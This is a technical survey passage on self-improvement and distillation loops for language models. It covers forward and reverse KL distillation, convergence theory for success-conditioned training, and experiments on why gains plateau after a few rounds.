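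Forward KL's guarantee covers one decision. In a longer task, a teacher's action may be good only because the teacher can complete the steps that follow. *When to Follow the Teacher* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between a safe route and a difficult one. In one version, the student takes the difficult route 10% of the time, and it succeeds on 10% of its difficult attempts and 90% of its safe ones. The teacher takes the difficult route 90% of the time and succeeds 90% of the time on either route.

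The student's overall success rate is 82% and the teacher's is 90%. If forward KL moves the student a tenth of the way toward the teacher in every state, the student takes the difficult route 18% of the time and succeeds in 18% of those attempts. Its overall success rate falls to 77%. If the student keeps moving toward the teacher, the rate falls as low as 70% and doesn't return to 82% until the student is seven-eighths of the way there.

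The first-order change in this setting depends on the teacher's average *advantage under the student*, which is the result when the teacher chooses one action and the student finishes, minus the result when the student does everything. This average is −0.64 at the first choice and +0.8 on the difficult route, but the student reaches that route only 10% of the time, so the total is −0.64 + 0.1 × 0.8 = −0.56.

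Sabbaghi and colleagues looked for the same effect in 512 mathematics answers by Qwen3-1.7B. In each answer, they replaced one token with the teacher's top choice and let the student finish. When they made the swap where a larger teacher disagreed most with the student, 9.6% of answers went from wrong to right and 9.8% from right to wrong. When the teacher was the same model with a solution in its input, the figures were 9.0% and 9.6%. In both cases, the teacher's preferred token was no more likely to help than to harm. They report no control in which the student finished the answer again without a swap, so some of these changes probably have nothing to do with the teacher.

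### Gradients that ignore later consequences

A student's early tokens affect how much it differs from the teacher on later tokens. The full gradient of an on-policy loss therefore has one term for the mismatch at each token and another for that token's effect on later mismatches. SDPO and OPSD keep only the first term. Agrawal and colleagues use a two-step task to show that omitting the second can change the final policy.

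The student chooses a, b or c, and then chooses again. It earns 1 if its first choice is b, and 0 otherwise. The teacher makes both choices uniformly at random, unless its first choice is a. In that case, its second choice follows a distribution that the student can't represent, and the student's best fit has a KL divergence of ln 2, or about 0.693.

The student starts with uniform choices, so its first choice already matches the teacher's. A token-by-token gradient has nothing to correct there, and the student continues to earn 1/3. The full gradient also counts the mismatch that follows a. If P is the probability of choosing a first, and the student splits the rest equally between b and c, the total loss is

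P ln(3P) + (1 − P) ln[3(1 − P)/2] + P ln 2.

Setting the derivative to zero gives 4P = 1 − P, so P = 1/5. The student then picks b with probability 2/5 and earns 2/5.

The example proves that the two gradients can lead to different policies, but not that the full gradient generally leads to more reward. The teacher earns only 1/3, and the gain comes from placing the reward on b. If the reward were on a instead, the full gradient would have lowered the student's reward from 1/3 to 1/5. The full gradient trains the student to avoid states where it can't match the teacher, which helps only if the student also does badly in those states.

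### DistIL and its guarantees

Agrawal and colleagues combine forward cross-entropy with the full gradient in an on-policy method they call DistIL. Each token's update has two parts:

1. It raises the log-probability of possible tokens in proportion to the teacher's probabilities for them.
2. It lowers the log-probability of the token the student chose in proportion to the average cross-entropy over the rest of the answer.

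DistIL can also learn from sampled teacher tokens, so the teacher can be a person or a model that doesn't reveal its probabilities.

The cross-entropy in the second part includes the teacher's own entropy, which the student can reduce by steering toward states where the teacher is more certain. Even a student that matched the teacher perfectly would keep changing in this way. This could be a disadvantage on unfamiliar problems, given the evidence that hinted teachers already suppress doubt.

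DistIL's improvement guarantee is the forward KL result that reward rises by the step size times the gap between the teacher's reward and the student's. It requires a small natural-gradient step, a student that can represent the direction toward the teacher, and a fixed distribution of states. Because of the last condition, the guarantee doesn't cover tasks like the one with the difficult route, where changing the first choice changes how often the student faces later ones.

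A second guarantee covers many rounds and extends the one for DAgger. In online learning, *regret* is the learner's total loss over all rounds minus the total loss of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. For suitable losses, DAgger's average regret per round approaches zero. So if some policy available to the learner agrees with the teacher on all the collected states, at least one of DAgger's policies agrees with the teacher almost as well on the states it visits itself.

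For DistIL, the bound on how far the student's reward falls short of the teacher's is, up to a constant factor,

√(σ²HC/2) · (2C₀/n)^(1/4) + (μHC/2) · √(2C₀/n).

Here n is the number of rounds and H is the number of steps. C is the largest ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's for any action, and C₀ is the largest forward KL in any state at the start. σ² measures how much the teacher's random choices affect its reward, and μ is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the teacher then takes over. Halving the first term takes 16 times as many rounds. With a deterministic teacher, the first term is zero, and halving the second takes four times as many rounds.

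The theorem covers a variant with a fixed teacher and no penalty for later mismatches, so it doesn't explain the benefit of the feature that distinguishes DistIL. C can also be very large for a language model. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.0001, the ratio is 9,000.

The most informative experiment used 738 very hard mathematics problems with worked solutions as hints. SDPO and OPSD differed only in their divergence here, and the starting models were so unlikely to solve the problems that GRPO learned nothing. Averaged over five tests, the results were:

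| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, or GRPO | 55.8 | 66.4 |
| Copying the solutions | 52.4 | 65.2 |
| SDPO, reverse KL | 56.1 | 67.3 |
| OPSD, forward KL | 57.1 | 67.4 |
| DistIL | 58.5 | 68.0 |

Switching from reverse to forward KL added 1.0 point for the smaller model and 0.1 for the larger. DistIL added another 1.4 and 0.6. These gains are modest, and each trained model's score comes from its best checkpoint up to step 100.

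After five hours of training with Qwen3-8B, DistIL averaged 76.1% on science questions, compared with 73.0% for SDPO and 71.1% for the better version of GRPO. On one science subject, removing DistIL's penalty for later mismatches made results worse and more variable. On programming, DistIL scored 48.2% and SDPO 46.7%, but that test appears to reuse the training problems, as SDPO's did.

### The case for reverse KL

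Reverse KL can be the better choice when the student can't copy the teacher. In the example with two indistinguishable situations, forward KL produced a policy that earned 0.56. Reverse KL rules out going left, because the teacher never goes left in the second situation, and going right, because the teacher never goes right in the first. The student therefore waits, which earns 0.8, the most it can earn without the hint.

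In *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026) study this setting, where the student may be unable to match the teacher, and find a weakness in DAgger-style training. Suppose policy G reaches a certain state once in 1,000 runs and has a loss of 10 there, while policy B reaches it in half of its runs and has a loss of 2. Neither has any loss elsewhere. G's average loss on its own runs is 0.01, and B's is 1. But if B collects the training data, G's average loss on that data is 5, compared with 1 for B, so the learner keeps B and collects more data of the same kind.

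The remedy is to multiply each loss by the candidate's probability of reaching that point divided by the data-collecting policy's, with the ratio capped at 1. For G the ratio is 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, which brings its estimated loss back to 0.01. The total loss from any one run is also limited. With these changes, the learner's reverse KL is within a constant factor of the best available student's, plus an error inversely proportional to the number of runs. The factor can still grow with the length of the answer.

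Liu and colleagues also show that reverse KL doesn't require on-policy data. If the teacher's full distribution is available in each state, the best achievable guarantee is the same whether the teacher or the student generates the answers. If only the teacher's probability for each generated token is available, learning from the student's answers can take far more data, because a student that never samples the teacher's most likely token gets no information about it.

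Results differ on whether forward or reverse KL works better. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-8B scored 65.97% after recursive training with forward KL, 60.42% with reverse KL and 17.99% with Jensen–Shannon, which shortened the answers too much. But reverse KL clearly worked best in *Learning from the Self-future* (2026), which tested self-distillation on diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing them in order.

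*PACED* (2026) uses forward KL when the teacher is a stronger model and reverse KL when teacher and student are already close. This rule also makes sense for the three-action problem, because the two losses give almost the same small step when the policies nearly match. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) proves that the gradient of reverse KL has no general upper limit, so a slight change in which answers the student samples can greatly change the update. Reverse KL can also reduce the variety of a model's answers.

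### Adding reward or a reference penalty

Adding the task's reward to the imitation loss, as Cursor does for its coding agent, can correct for a misleading teacher, but only if the reward carries enough weight. In the example with the difficult route, the reward term contributes +0.15 to the first-order change and the imitation term contributes −0.56 times its weight, so the student improves only if that weight is below about 0.26. Sabbaghi and colleagues prove that for any fixed weight, there is a task where the combined step lowers reward even though the teacher is better than the student.

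The proposed alternative, AOPD, multiplies each teacher action's term in the forward KL loss by that action's advantage under the student. This trains the student toward teacher actions that help it and away from those that don't. For a small enough exact step, the new policy's expected advantage in each state is proportional to the squared advantage averaged over the teacher's actions, which can't be negative. In the route example, the first-order change becomes +0.62 instead of −0.56.

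Measuring each advantage directly would mean trying many alternative tokens and finishing the answer from each, so AOPD estimates the advantages from ordinary attempts. If an attempt does better than the others in its group, the update reinforces its tokens, most strongly those to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does. If the attempt does worse, the update suppresses its tokens and promotes the teacher's alternatives. Sabbaghi and colleagues cap the ratio of teacher to student probability at 4, since a few rare tokens could otherwise dominate the update.

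With thinking off for both teacher and student, the self-distillation results on AIME 2024 were:

| Model | Before | GRPO | OPSD | AOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.7% | 22.3% | 15.6% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.5% | 30.6% | 41.7% | 52.1% |

AOPD didn't always do best. On 50 biology questions, it lowered another Qwen3 model's accuracy from 36% to 32%, while OPSD raised it to 44%. With a larger model as the teacher, AOPD reached 35.0% on AIME, compared with 32.1% for plain forward KL and 25.0% for KDRL, an earlier method that adds reward to imitation. AOPD also gives up one advantage of self-distillation. When every attempt in a group fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing, however useful the hint.

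*β-OPSD* adds a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from a reference policy. The best policy under this objective is a weighted geometric average of the reference and the hinted teacher, so the method mixes their logits and trains the student to match the result. When β = 1, the target is the teacher itself, as in ordinary OPSD. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the method improved on OPSD by an average of 5.74 points on mathematics tests.

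A target closer to the reference isn't always safer, though. In the three-action example, with the student as the reference, a geometric average that gives the teacher a quarter of the weight earns 0.437, less than either the student or the teacher earns.

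## Where does the loop settle in theory?

When the reward comes from outside the learner, as with a game result or a known answer, it is possible to prove where repeated rounds lead. The size of a single round's gain has a simple formula. Ghosh and colleagues derived it for their return-weighted target, whose average reward is the mean squared reward divided by J, the current policy's average. Since the mean square equals J² plus the variance,

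J(improved) = J · (1 + variance / J²).

When the average reward is 0.5 and the variance of the reward is 0.04, a learner that copies the target exactly raises its average reward by 16%. With a variance of 0.0001, the increase is only 0.04%. A nearly deterministic policy in a predictable environment has a variance close to zero, so it stalls whether or not it is good.

Such a stall can be temporary. Suppose that 99.9% of the time a policy takes an action with reward 0.5, that it otherwise takes one with reward 1, and that each round doubles the odds of the better action. The average reward rises only from 0.501 to 0.516 in the first five rounds, but reaches 0.753 after ten and 0.985 after fifteen. If the policy never took the better action, the average would stay at 0.5.

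For a pass-or-fail reward, the variance is J(1 − J), and the formula gives J(improved) = 1 for any starting success rate above zero, so one round would make the learner perfect. In practice it doesn't, partly because some successes come from luck that the learner can't copy, and partly because the learner trains on a limited number of samples.

### Convergence with exact values

When outcomes depend on luck, the learner can copy only the actions in its successful runs. With unlimited data, its new probability for each action is the old one times Q/V, where Q is the expected total reward after that action and V is the average of Q over the policy's actions in that state. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, writes the same factor as 1 + advantage/V, where the advantage is Q − V. An action worth 20% more than average therefore becomes 20% more likely.

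When the slot machines pay out 50% and 60% of the time, the odds of choosing the better one grow by a factor of 1.2 per round, so going from 50–50 to 90–10 takes about 12 rounds. If they paid out 59% and 60% of the time, it would take about 131 rounds, though the learner would lose little by choosing the wrong one.

Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, proved that this update converges to an optimal policy in tasks with many steps. Their proof has four main requirements:

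- All rewards are positive.
- The learner knows the exact value of every action.
- The learner can represent any policy, as a table can.
- The starting policy gives every action some probability.

A round raises a state's value whenever the actions the policy takes there differ in value. With finitely many states and actions, the remaining gap eventually shrinks at least as fast as a geometric series, but progress can be slower with continuous actions.

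Adding a constant to the rewards easily meets the first requirement, but it slows the loop. For example, adding 1 to both slot machines' average payouts cuts the factor from 1.2 to 1.07. Taking exponentials of the rewards also makes them positive, but Štrupl and colleagues showed that this can change which policy is optimal. A guaranteed reward of 0.6 is better than a coin flip between 0 and 1, which averages 0.5. After taking exponentials, the guaranteed reward becomes 1.82 and the coin flip averages 1.86, so the loop would learn to choose the coin flip.

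The fourth requirement, *coverage*, matters most for language models. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, proved that without full coverage the loop converges to the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy already takes. The loop can't add new actions because multiplying a probability of zero by any reward leaves it at zero.

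Brun and Sun also bound how many rounds convergence takes. For a single decision, the number of rounds needed to come within ε of the best reward grows only with log(1/ε). For tasks with many steps, their bound grows as (1/ε)^p. If each step's reward counts for 10% less than the previous one's, and every state has an action worth at least half the maximum under the starting policy, then p ≈ 98, which makes the bound too large to be useful for planning. Štrupl and colleagues' faster rate must eventually apply, but neither proof shows when.

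Ordinary policy iteration needs far fewer rounds, but Brun and Sun see some advantage in the slower method because it changes the policy gradually and keeps trying every action it started with. A learner that has to estimate action values from its own attempts needs that variety.

### Retraining on what people choose

A similar loop can arise without anyone planning it. People generate several images and publish the one they like best, and developers then train the next image generator on the published images. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) models a user who sees K images and picks each one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is how much the user likes that image.

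When K is large, each round multiplies an image's probability by e^r, where r is its reward, and rescales. After t rounds the factor is e^(tr), so small differences in reward compound. If two kinds of image start out equally common and have rewards of 1 and 0.9, the first is 2.7 times as common after ten rounds and 148 times as common after fifty. Ferbach and colleagues point out that t rounds give the same result as maximising reward with a KL penalty of weight 1/t. Each further round therefore weakens the effective penalty for moving away from the original model, even if the training settings stay the same.

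Variance determines the speed here too. The average of e^r rises each round by at least

(K − 1)/K · variance of e^r / largest e^r.

The variance eventually falls to zero, and the model converges to its starting distribution restricted to the images with the highest reward. This result assumes that the starting model gives those images positive probability, that each new model fits its data exactly, and that preferences stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) drops the last assumption and finds that the loop can settle elsewhere if users' tastes change in response to what the model shows them.

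Ferbach and colleagues tested the prediction on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They retrained a generator for ten rounds, each time on 2,500 images selected from 50,000 of its own. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, the generator ended up producing almost only airplanes. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in its predicted class, whichever that was, the class proportions still drifted. They grew steadily more unequal because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, although nobody had chosen to favour those classes.

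Adding real images to every round kept the classes roughly balanced while still raising the reward. In theory, when users choose from four images and their choices make up 20% of the training data, the KL divergence from the reference data never exceeds ln 4 (about 1.386), however many rounds follow. This limit no longer holds once the chosen images reach 25% of the data.

### Can correct answers teach correct reasoning?

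A loop like STaR, which checks only final answers, could settle at high scores while the model's reasoning still contains mistakes. *RL-STaR* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) works out when those mistakes disappear.

Their simplest case has two reasoning steps with two options each, and a second mistake cancels the first. If each step is right 60% of the time, both are right in 36% of attempts and both are wrong in 16%. The check passes both kinds, for a total of 52%. Sound reasoning makes up 0.36/0.52, or 69%, of what passes, so a model that fits this data exactly gets each step right 69% of the time. Further rounds give:

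| Completed rounds | Each step right | Final answer right | Bad reasoning among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 52.0% | 30.8% |
| 1 | 69.2% | 57.4% | 16.5% |
| 2 | 83.5% | 72.5% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 96.2% | 92.8% | 0.2% |

Each round squares the odds that a step is correct, so odds of 1.5 become 2.25, then 5.06. At exactly 50%, the odds are 1 and squaring them changes nothing. Below 50%, squaring shrinks the odds. A model that starts with each step right 40% of the time also gets 52% of its answers right, but it converges to getting every answer right with every reasoning step wrong.

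Chang and colleagues proved a version for any number of steps and options. The model converges to correct reasoning if it beats random guessing at every step or all but one. If it does no better than chance at two steps, nothing improves. The proof assumes that the model fits its data exactly, that all wrong options at a step are equally likely, and that each step depends only on the one before.

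The last assumption is essential, and ordinary language models don't meet it because they can also read the question. In the two-step example, a model that sees the question can learn after one round to reach the right answer from either intermediate result. Every attempt then passes, so the filter has nothing to remove, and bad reasoning stays at about 31% of the training data forever. Chang and colleagues argue that real models rely mostly on recent steps, which would make the assumption approximately true.

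The experiments used small language models on tasks such as converting numbers to binary. To match the theory, the researchers restricted how much text the models could process and retrained them to start with chosen error rates. Accuracy rose faster than predicted because the models gave extra probability to the most common steps in their data. When two steps started at chance, accuracy still rose somewhat for the same reason, but did not approach the optimum.

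Sharing parameters between situations can also trap a learner. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) gives a counterexample with two equally common prompts, where the learner picks one of two subtasks at each of two steps. Picking the first subtask twice always passes the check. Picking the second twice passes for only one of the prompts, and mixing them never passes. If the learner uses the same probability p of picking the first subtask everywhere, its success rate is

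p² + (1 − p)²/2.

This expression falls as p goes from 0 to 1/3, then rises. A learner that starts at p = 0.2 can therefore improve by picking the right subtask less often. Its success rate climbs from 36% to 50% and stops there, while a learner that starts at p = 0.4 reaches 100%. With a separate probability for each prompt, both would reach 100%. Positive coverage is not enough to guarantee 100% success when the learner can't adjust its behaviour in each situation separately.

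### What limited samples change

The results so far assume that the learner has access to its whole target distribution. With a finite sample, a rare good action may never appear in the training data.

*A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory around this limit. Each round, the model tries n questions and trains on its correct answers. A better model produces more correct answers from the same number of questions, which reduces sampling error in the next round.

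If x is the current success rate, the next one is, with high probability, at least

F(x) = 1 − γ − [A / (c√n)] / √(x − B/√n).

The theory assumes that for all but a fraction γ of questions, the model's success rate is at least c times its average. A increases with the number of models that training could produce, and both A and B increase with the confidence required. The square root in the denominator comes from the number of demonstrations, which is about xn. The B/√n term allows for a round in which, by chance, fewer attempts pass than expected.

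Take F(x) = 0.95 − 0.1/√(x − 0.02), with constants chosen for illustration. From a success rate of 0.20, the guarantee rises to 0.71 after one round, 0.83 after two and 0.84 after three, where it stops. Four times as many questions would halve both 0.1 and 0.02:

| Questions per round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit | Progress guaranteed only from above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.032 |
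| 4n | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.013 |

Below 0.032, too few attempts pass for the first row to guarantee any progress. Above 0.84, progress isn't guaranteed either, because the possible sampling error is larger than the room left for improvement. A model that starts at 0.90 is guaranteed only 0.84 after the next round.

These numbers are a bound, so a model can keep improving after its guarantee stops, or start improving from below the lower threshold. The bound is hard to apply to real models. With a million possible models, 99% confidence and c = 0.5, reducing the first constant to 0.1 would take about 15,000 questions per round, and a large network can represent vastly more than a million models. Liu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning explores only a small part of that range.

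The theory's qualitative predictions are easier to test. Liu and colleagues ran three rounds with Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, and varied the number of questions:

| Questions per round | Before | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 27.5% | 21.6% | 23.5% |
| 1,200 | 27.5% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| 1,800 | 27.5% | 28.4% | 30.3% |
| 2,400 | 27.5% | 28.7% | 30.7% |

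Accuracy fell when the first round used 600 questions, which gave about 165 correct answers to train on, but rose when it used 2,400, which gave about 660. The starting score is very low for this model, so the test setup probably limited its reasoning. The size of the gains may therefore not carry over to normal use.

Allowing 16 attempts per question and keeping the first correct answer raised the final score from 30.7% to 32.9%. In the theory, extra attempts help by producing more demonstrations and by keeping easy questions from dominating the training data. If the model solves one question 80% of the time and another 10% of the time, a single attempt makes the easier question eight times as likely to enter the training data. With 16 attempts, the easier question is only 1.2 times as likely to enter.

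Difficulty also mattered, as predicted. On easy problems from DeepMind Mathematics, a collection of generated exercises, a one-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 18.9% to 36.1% in three rounds, while Qwen3-32B fell from 97.9% to 96.7%. On GSM8K, the same Llama model fell from 3.0% to 2.7%.

### When should easy problems come first?

A model that rarely solves hard problems can get more demonstrations from easy ones, and then apply what it has learned to harder ones. Liu and colleagues compared this *curriculum*, which moves up one difficulty level per round, with a baseline that draws equally from all levels in every round. Both used the same number of questions and rounds.

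They proved that the curriculum has a higher guaranteed final success rate when three conditions hold:

1. The model starts out good enough to get a useful number of correct answers.
2. Each round has enough questions.
3. The gaps between difficulty levels are moderate and predictable.

If the levels are almost equally hard, their order makes little difference. If the gaps in difficulty are too large, training on one level leaves the model with too few correct answers on the next. The required number of questions grows without limit as the gaps become very large. Near a critical number of questions, the range of starting success rates for which the theory favours the curriculum shrinks sharply.

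The theorem compares two lower bounds, so it can't prove that the curriculum will produce the better model. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to find the length of the shortest path between two points in a network, a task whose difficulty they could control. As they widened the gaps between difficulty levels, the curriculum's advantage first grew and then shrank. It was usually largest when the model's success rate on the easiest level was at least 15% to 41% higher, in relative terms, than on the next. For starting success rates between 35% and 55%, the curriculum usually began to beat the baseline at 2,000 to 3,000 questions per round.

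They also tested Qwen3-8B on DeepMind Mathematics, which has easy, medium and hard versions of each type of exercise. Between the equal mixture and a strict curriculum, they tried four intermediate schedules that favoured one level per round but still included the others. These are the results for four of the ten exercise types they report, in percentage points relative to the equal mixture:

| Exercise type | Best intermediate schedule | Strict curriculum |
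|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting several numbers | +17.1 | +10.6 |
| Multiplying and dividing several numbers | +12.3 | +10.5 |
| Nearest whole-number root | +2.5 | −6.6 |
| Place value | +0.3 | −3.1 |

An intermediate schedule did best on nine of the ten types, while the strict curriculum did worse than the equal mixture on four. The gains on arithmetic are much larger than their standard errors of two to four points, but the place-value gain is smaller than its standard error of 0.7 points. Picking the best of several schedules after seeing the results also makes the gains look larger than they are. Liu and colleagues left out exercise types whose levels differed too little in difficulty or whose results hardly changed with the schedule, so the ten types don't show how often a curriculum helps in general.

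## Why do gains stop after a few rounds in practice?

When a training loop checks the policy's outputs against known answers, most of the gains usually come in the first round or two. Accuracy then levels off, and in some experiments it falls. The finite-sample theory allows for both outcomes, but experiments suggest more specific causes, and researchers have tested remedies for most of them.

### Scores by round

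*Better, Faster* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested STaR and ReST-EM on school mathematics (GSM8K) and on multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam (MedQA). Each model first learned from about 1,000 solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, then practised on problems that came with answers but no reasoning. The paper compared both loops with its own method, HSIR, which selects training data differently.

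*EvoCoT* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) started from models already trained with GRPO and concentrated on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts. Given the answer, the model writes reasoning that leads to it. It then trains on finishing that reasoning from a partial copy, which gets shorter until only the question remains.

| Loop | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
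| STaR, three Qwen2.5 models | 62.5 | 64.3 | 65.1 | 64.8 |
| ReST-EM, same models | 62.5 | 67.2 | 69.0 | 69.7 |
| HSIR, same models | 62.5 | 69.2 | 70.7 | 71.3 |
| EvoCoT, Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2 | 52.2 | 53.5 | 52.9 |
| EvoCoT, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.6 | 64.3 | 66.7 | 65.8 |
| EvoCoT, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5 | 20.2 | 20.4 | 19.3 |

The first three rows show averages over MedQA and GSM8K, and the others show averages over six mathematics tests. When Zhong and colleagues ran the smallest model for five rounds on MedQA, STaR and ReST-EM both improved and then declined. HSIR kept improving, but by less each round. STaR's training set grew in each of the first three rounds, from 5,700 to 6,400 examples, so a shrinking supply of data can't explain why it stalled.

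In EvoCoT's third round, Llama's drop is much harder to attribute to chance than Qwen2.5-7B's. Qwen's average would have risen if the model had solved three more competition problems, one on a test of 30 and two on a test of 40. Llama's GSM8K accuracy fell from 80.5% to 73.3%, which is about 95 more wrong answers on a test of roughly 1,300 problems.

Sampling more attempts per problem mostly makes gains level off sooner. In *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model on visual mathematics problems. Sampling 16 attempts per problem instead of four gave a score 3.89 points higher after one round, but 0.39 points lower after five.

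### Problems that give no signal

A problem is most useful while the model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails. Both GRPO and filtering learn little or nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail. With eight attempts per problem, the chance of a mixed group, with both right and wrong answers, is:

| Model's success rate on the problem | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
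| 5% or 95% | 34% |
| 1% or 99% | 8% |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.8% |

As a model improves, its success rate approaches 100% on more problems but stays near zero on the hardest. On EvoCoT's hard problems, plain GRPO got about 0 to 5 of every 256 attempts right. In the medical experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model failed all ten attempts on more than 500 of about 8,300 questions. *Teaching Language Models to Self-Improve through Interactive Demonstrations* (2023) describes a related shortage in a loop that trains on corrected versions of the model's own failed attempts. The model made fewer mistakes each round, and the remaining ones were harder to correct.

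Some problems can never help the model improve. Liu and colleagues found more than 30 with wrong reference answers, about 10% of those their models persistently failed. One asks what Henry spends on nine pills a day for 14 days, but its reference answer, $41, is the cost of a single day. On other problems the reference answer was right, but the model couldn't reason its way to it. In one case it calculated that a juggler could handle 11 objects, then wrote the supplied answer, 13, at the end. EvoCoT then has no valid reasoning to train on, which may be why it improved Llama so little.

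### Exploring on purpose

Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *SIME*, measured the problem on a simulated robot arm that moves a can. They tried 1,000 starting positions ten times each. The robot either succeeded every time or failed every time from 91% of the positions, including 32% where it always failed. The policy sampled its actions randomly, but it kept using the same approach from the same position.

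Their remedy adds noise to the policy's internal encoding of what the robot observes, so the robot may, for example, reach for an object from the other side. The noise fades as the policy refines its planned movement, which keeps the final motion precise. The share of all-or-nothing positions fell from 91% to 44%, and the share with no success fell from 32% to 21%. Average success during practice dropped by about 8%, but the successes were more useful for training.

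Over five rounds, the loop without this noise improved at first, but then its gains shrank and even vanished. With the noise, the robot kept improving over the five rounds, so exploration postponed the plateau. The noise has to change the robot's approach, not just its movement. When Jin and colleagues added it to the robot's actions instead, one round of training lowered success from 65.8% to 59.1%.

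They also tested a real robot arm that places one cup inside another. Its success rate rose from 34% to 48% after one ordinary round and to 74% after one with exploration. Each figure comes from 50 attempts, five from each of ten starting positions, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Salvaging failed attempts

HSIR also gets training data from failed attempts. A model often reaches the right answer partway through its reasoning and then abandons it. HSIR cuts the reasoning at that point and prompts the model to answer immediately. Nearly 70% of the medical questions with no correct attempt had at least one attempt that could be salvaged this way. After one round with the smallest model, this gave 44.5% accuracy on MedQA, compared with 41.6% for ReST-EM. Filtering out repetitive solutions as well raised it to 45.3%.

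The medical questions have only four options, so a model that considers several of them will often mention the right one by chance. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, the model wavers between two options and the method cuts the attempt right after "perhaps the answer is D," so training on it rewards a guess. The method still raised accuracy, but by 6.7, 1.5 and 0.65 points in successive rounds, so there is clearer evidence that it raises the plateau than that it delays it.

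### Easy problems take over the training set

Easy problems produce more correct answers, so they fill more of the training set. Guo and colleagues sorted their problems into five difficulty levels. The original set was balanced, but in the training data the model generated, the easiest level made up 51.1% and the hardest had almost disappeared. In later rounds, the share of problems that the model always solved kept growing.

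Answers to hard problems also became too short. The hardest problems had the longest answers in the first round, but by the fifth their average length had fallen by 56.5% to 136 tokens, the shortest of any level. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) found a similar shift towards easy problems in text-only mathematics, where progress stopped after the third round.

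Guo and colleagues then changed the balance in four ways, using eight attempts per problem:

| Change to the training data | Trained task, after round 5 | Average of three tests, after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 41.0 |
| Keep at most four correct answers per problem | 44.7 | 41.8 |
| Repeat answers until every solved problem appears equally often | 45.7 | 42.8 |
| Make more attempts at problems the model often fails | 45.7 | 42.5 |
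| Make more attempts that start partway through a correct solution | 45.8 | 42.3 |

The ordinary loop's average peaked at 41.3 and fell to 41.0 by the fifth round. All four variants had their best average in the fifth round, so rebalancing postponed the decline at least that long. But rebalancing added little compared with the 9.8 points that the ordinary loop had already added. Repeating existing answers gave the best average, which suggests that the balance of the data mattered as much as new solutions did.

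The robot experiments give stronger evidence for training on hard cases. Jin and colleagues kept only successes from starting positions where the robot failed more than half the time. Training on these 40 runs raised the success rate from 65.8% to 72.9%. Training on all 310 successful runs raised it to 70.8%, and training on 40 chosen at random raised it to 67.2%. The standard deviations are two to three points, so the 40 hard cases were about as good as the full set and probably better than a random sample of the same size.

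### Fitting its own solutions too closely

A model can also keep its score on the practised task while losing other skills. Zhong and colleagues tested this with IRPO, which trains on pairs of the model's own answers and raises the probability of the right one relative to the wrong one. Each round continues from the last round's weights. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K and also tested it on medical questions:

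| After round | IRPO, GSM8K | IRPO, MedQA | HSIR version, MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.4 | 52.6 | 53.5 |
| 2 | 92.0 | 48.4 | 53.6 |
| 3 | 91.9 | 41.3 | 53.5 |

A developer who checked only mathematics would have seen a plateau that looked harmless. The HSIR version, which uses the same kind of training but selects its answers differently, avoided the loss.

EvoCoT has a milder form of the problem. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B went from 68.2% to 89.9% on its training problems, but its average on the six tests rose only from 63.6% to 66.7%. Much of what it learned apparently applied only to the problems it had practised.

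Restarting from the base model each round is a common precaution that keeps errors and habits from building up in the weights, but they can still build up in the data because the latest model generates the next training set. The STaR and ReST-EM runs by Zhong and colleagues restarted every round, as did the ordinary loop in Guo and colleagues' experiments, and all of them still levelled off or declined, so restarting doesn't remove the plateau. It may protect other skills, though the HSIR version in the table kept its medical score without restarting.

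### Theorem proving as a long test

Formal mathematics is a good place to run the loop for a long time. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, a program checks every step, so a proof with two mistakes that cancel out still fails. But the loop can still run out of theorems it can prove.

*Designing Game of Theorems* (2019) predicted this stall with a thought experiment. Suppose a prover trains on 100 theorems from a proof library plus Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Once it can prove the 100 theorems, small improvements no longer change its results, because Goldbach's conjecture is far too hard. The paper proposed having the system invent intermediate conjectures. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* later showed that expert iteration can progress to harder theorems if its starting set covers a wide enough range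 of difficulty.

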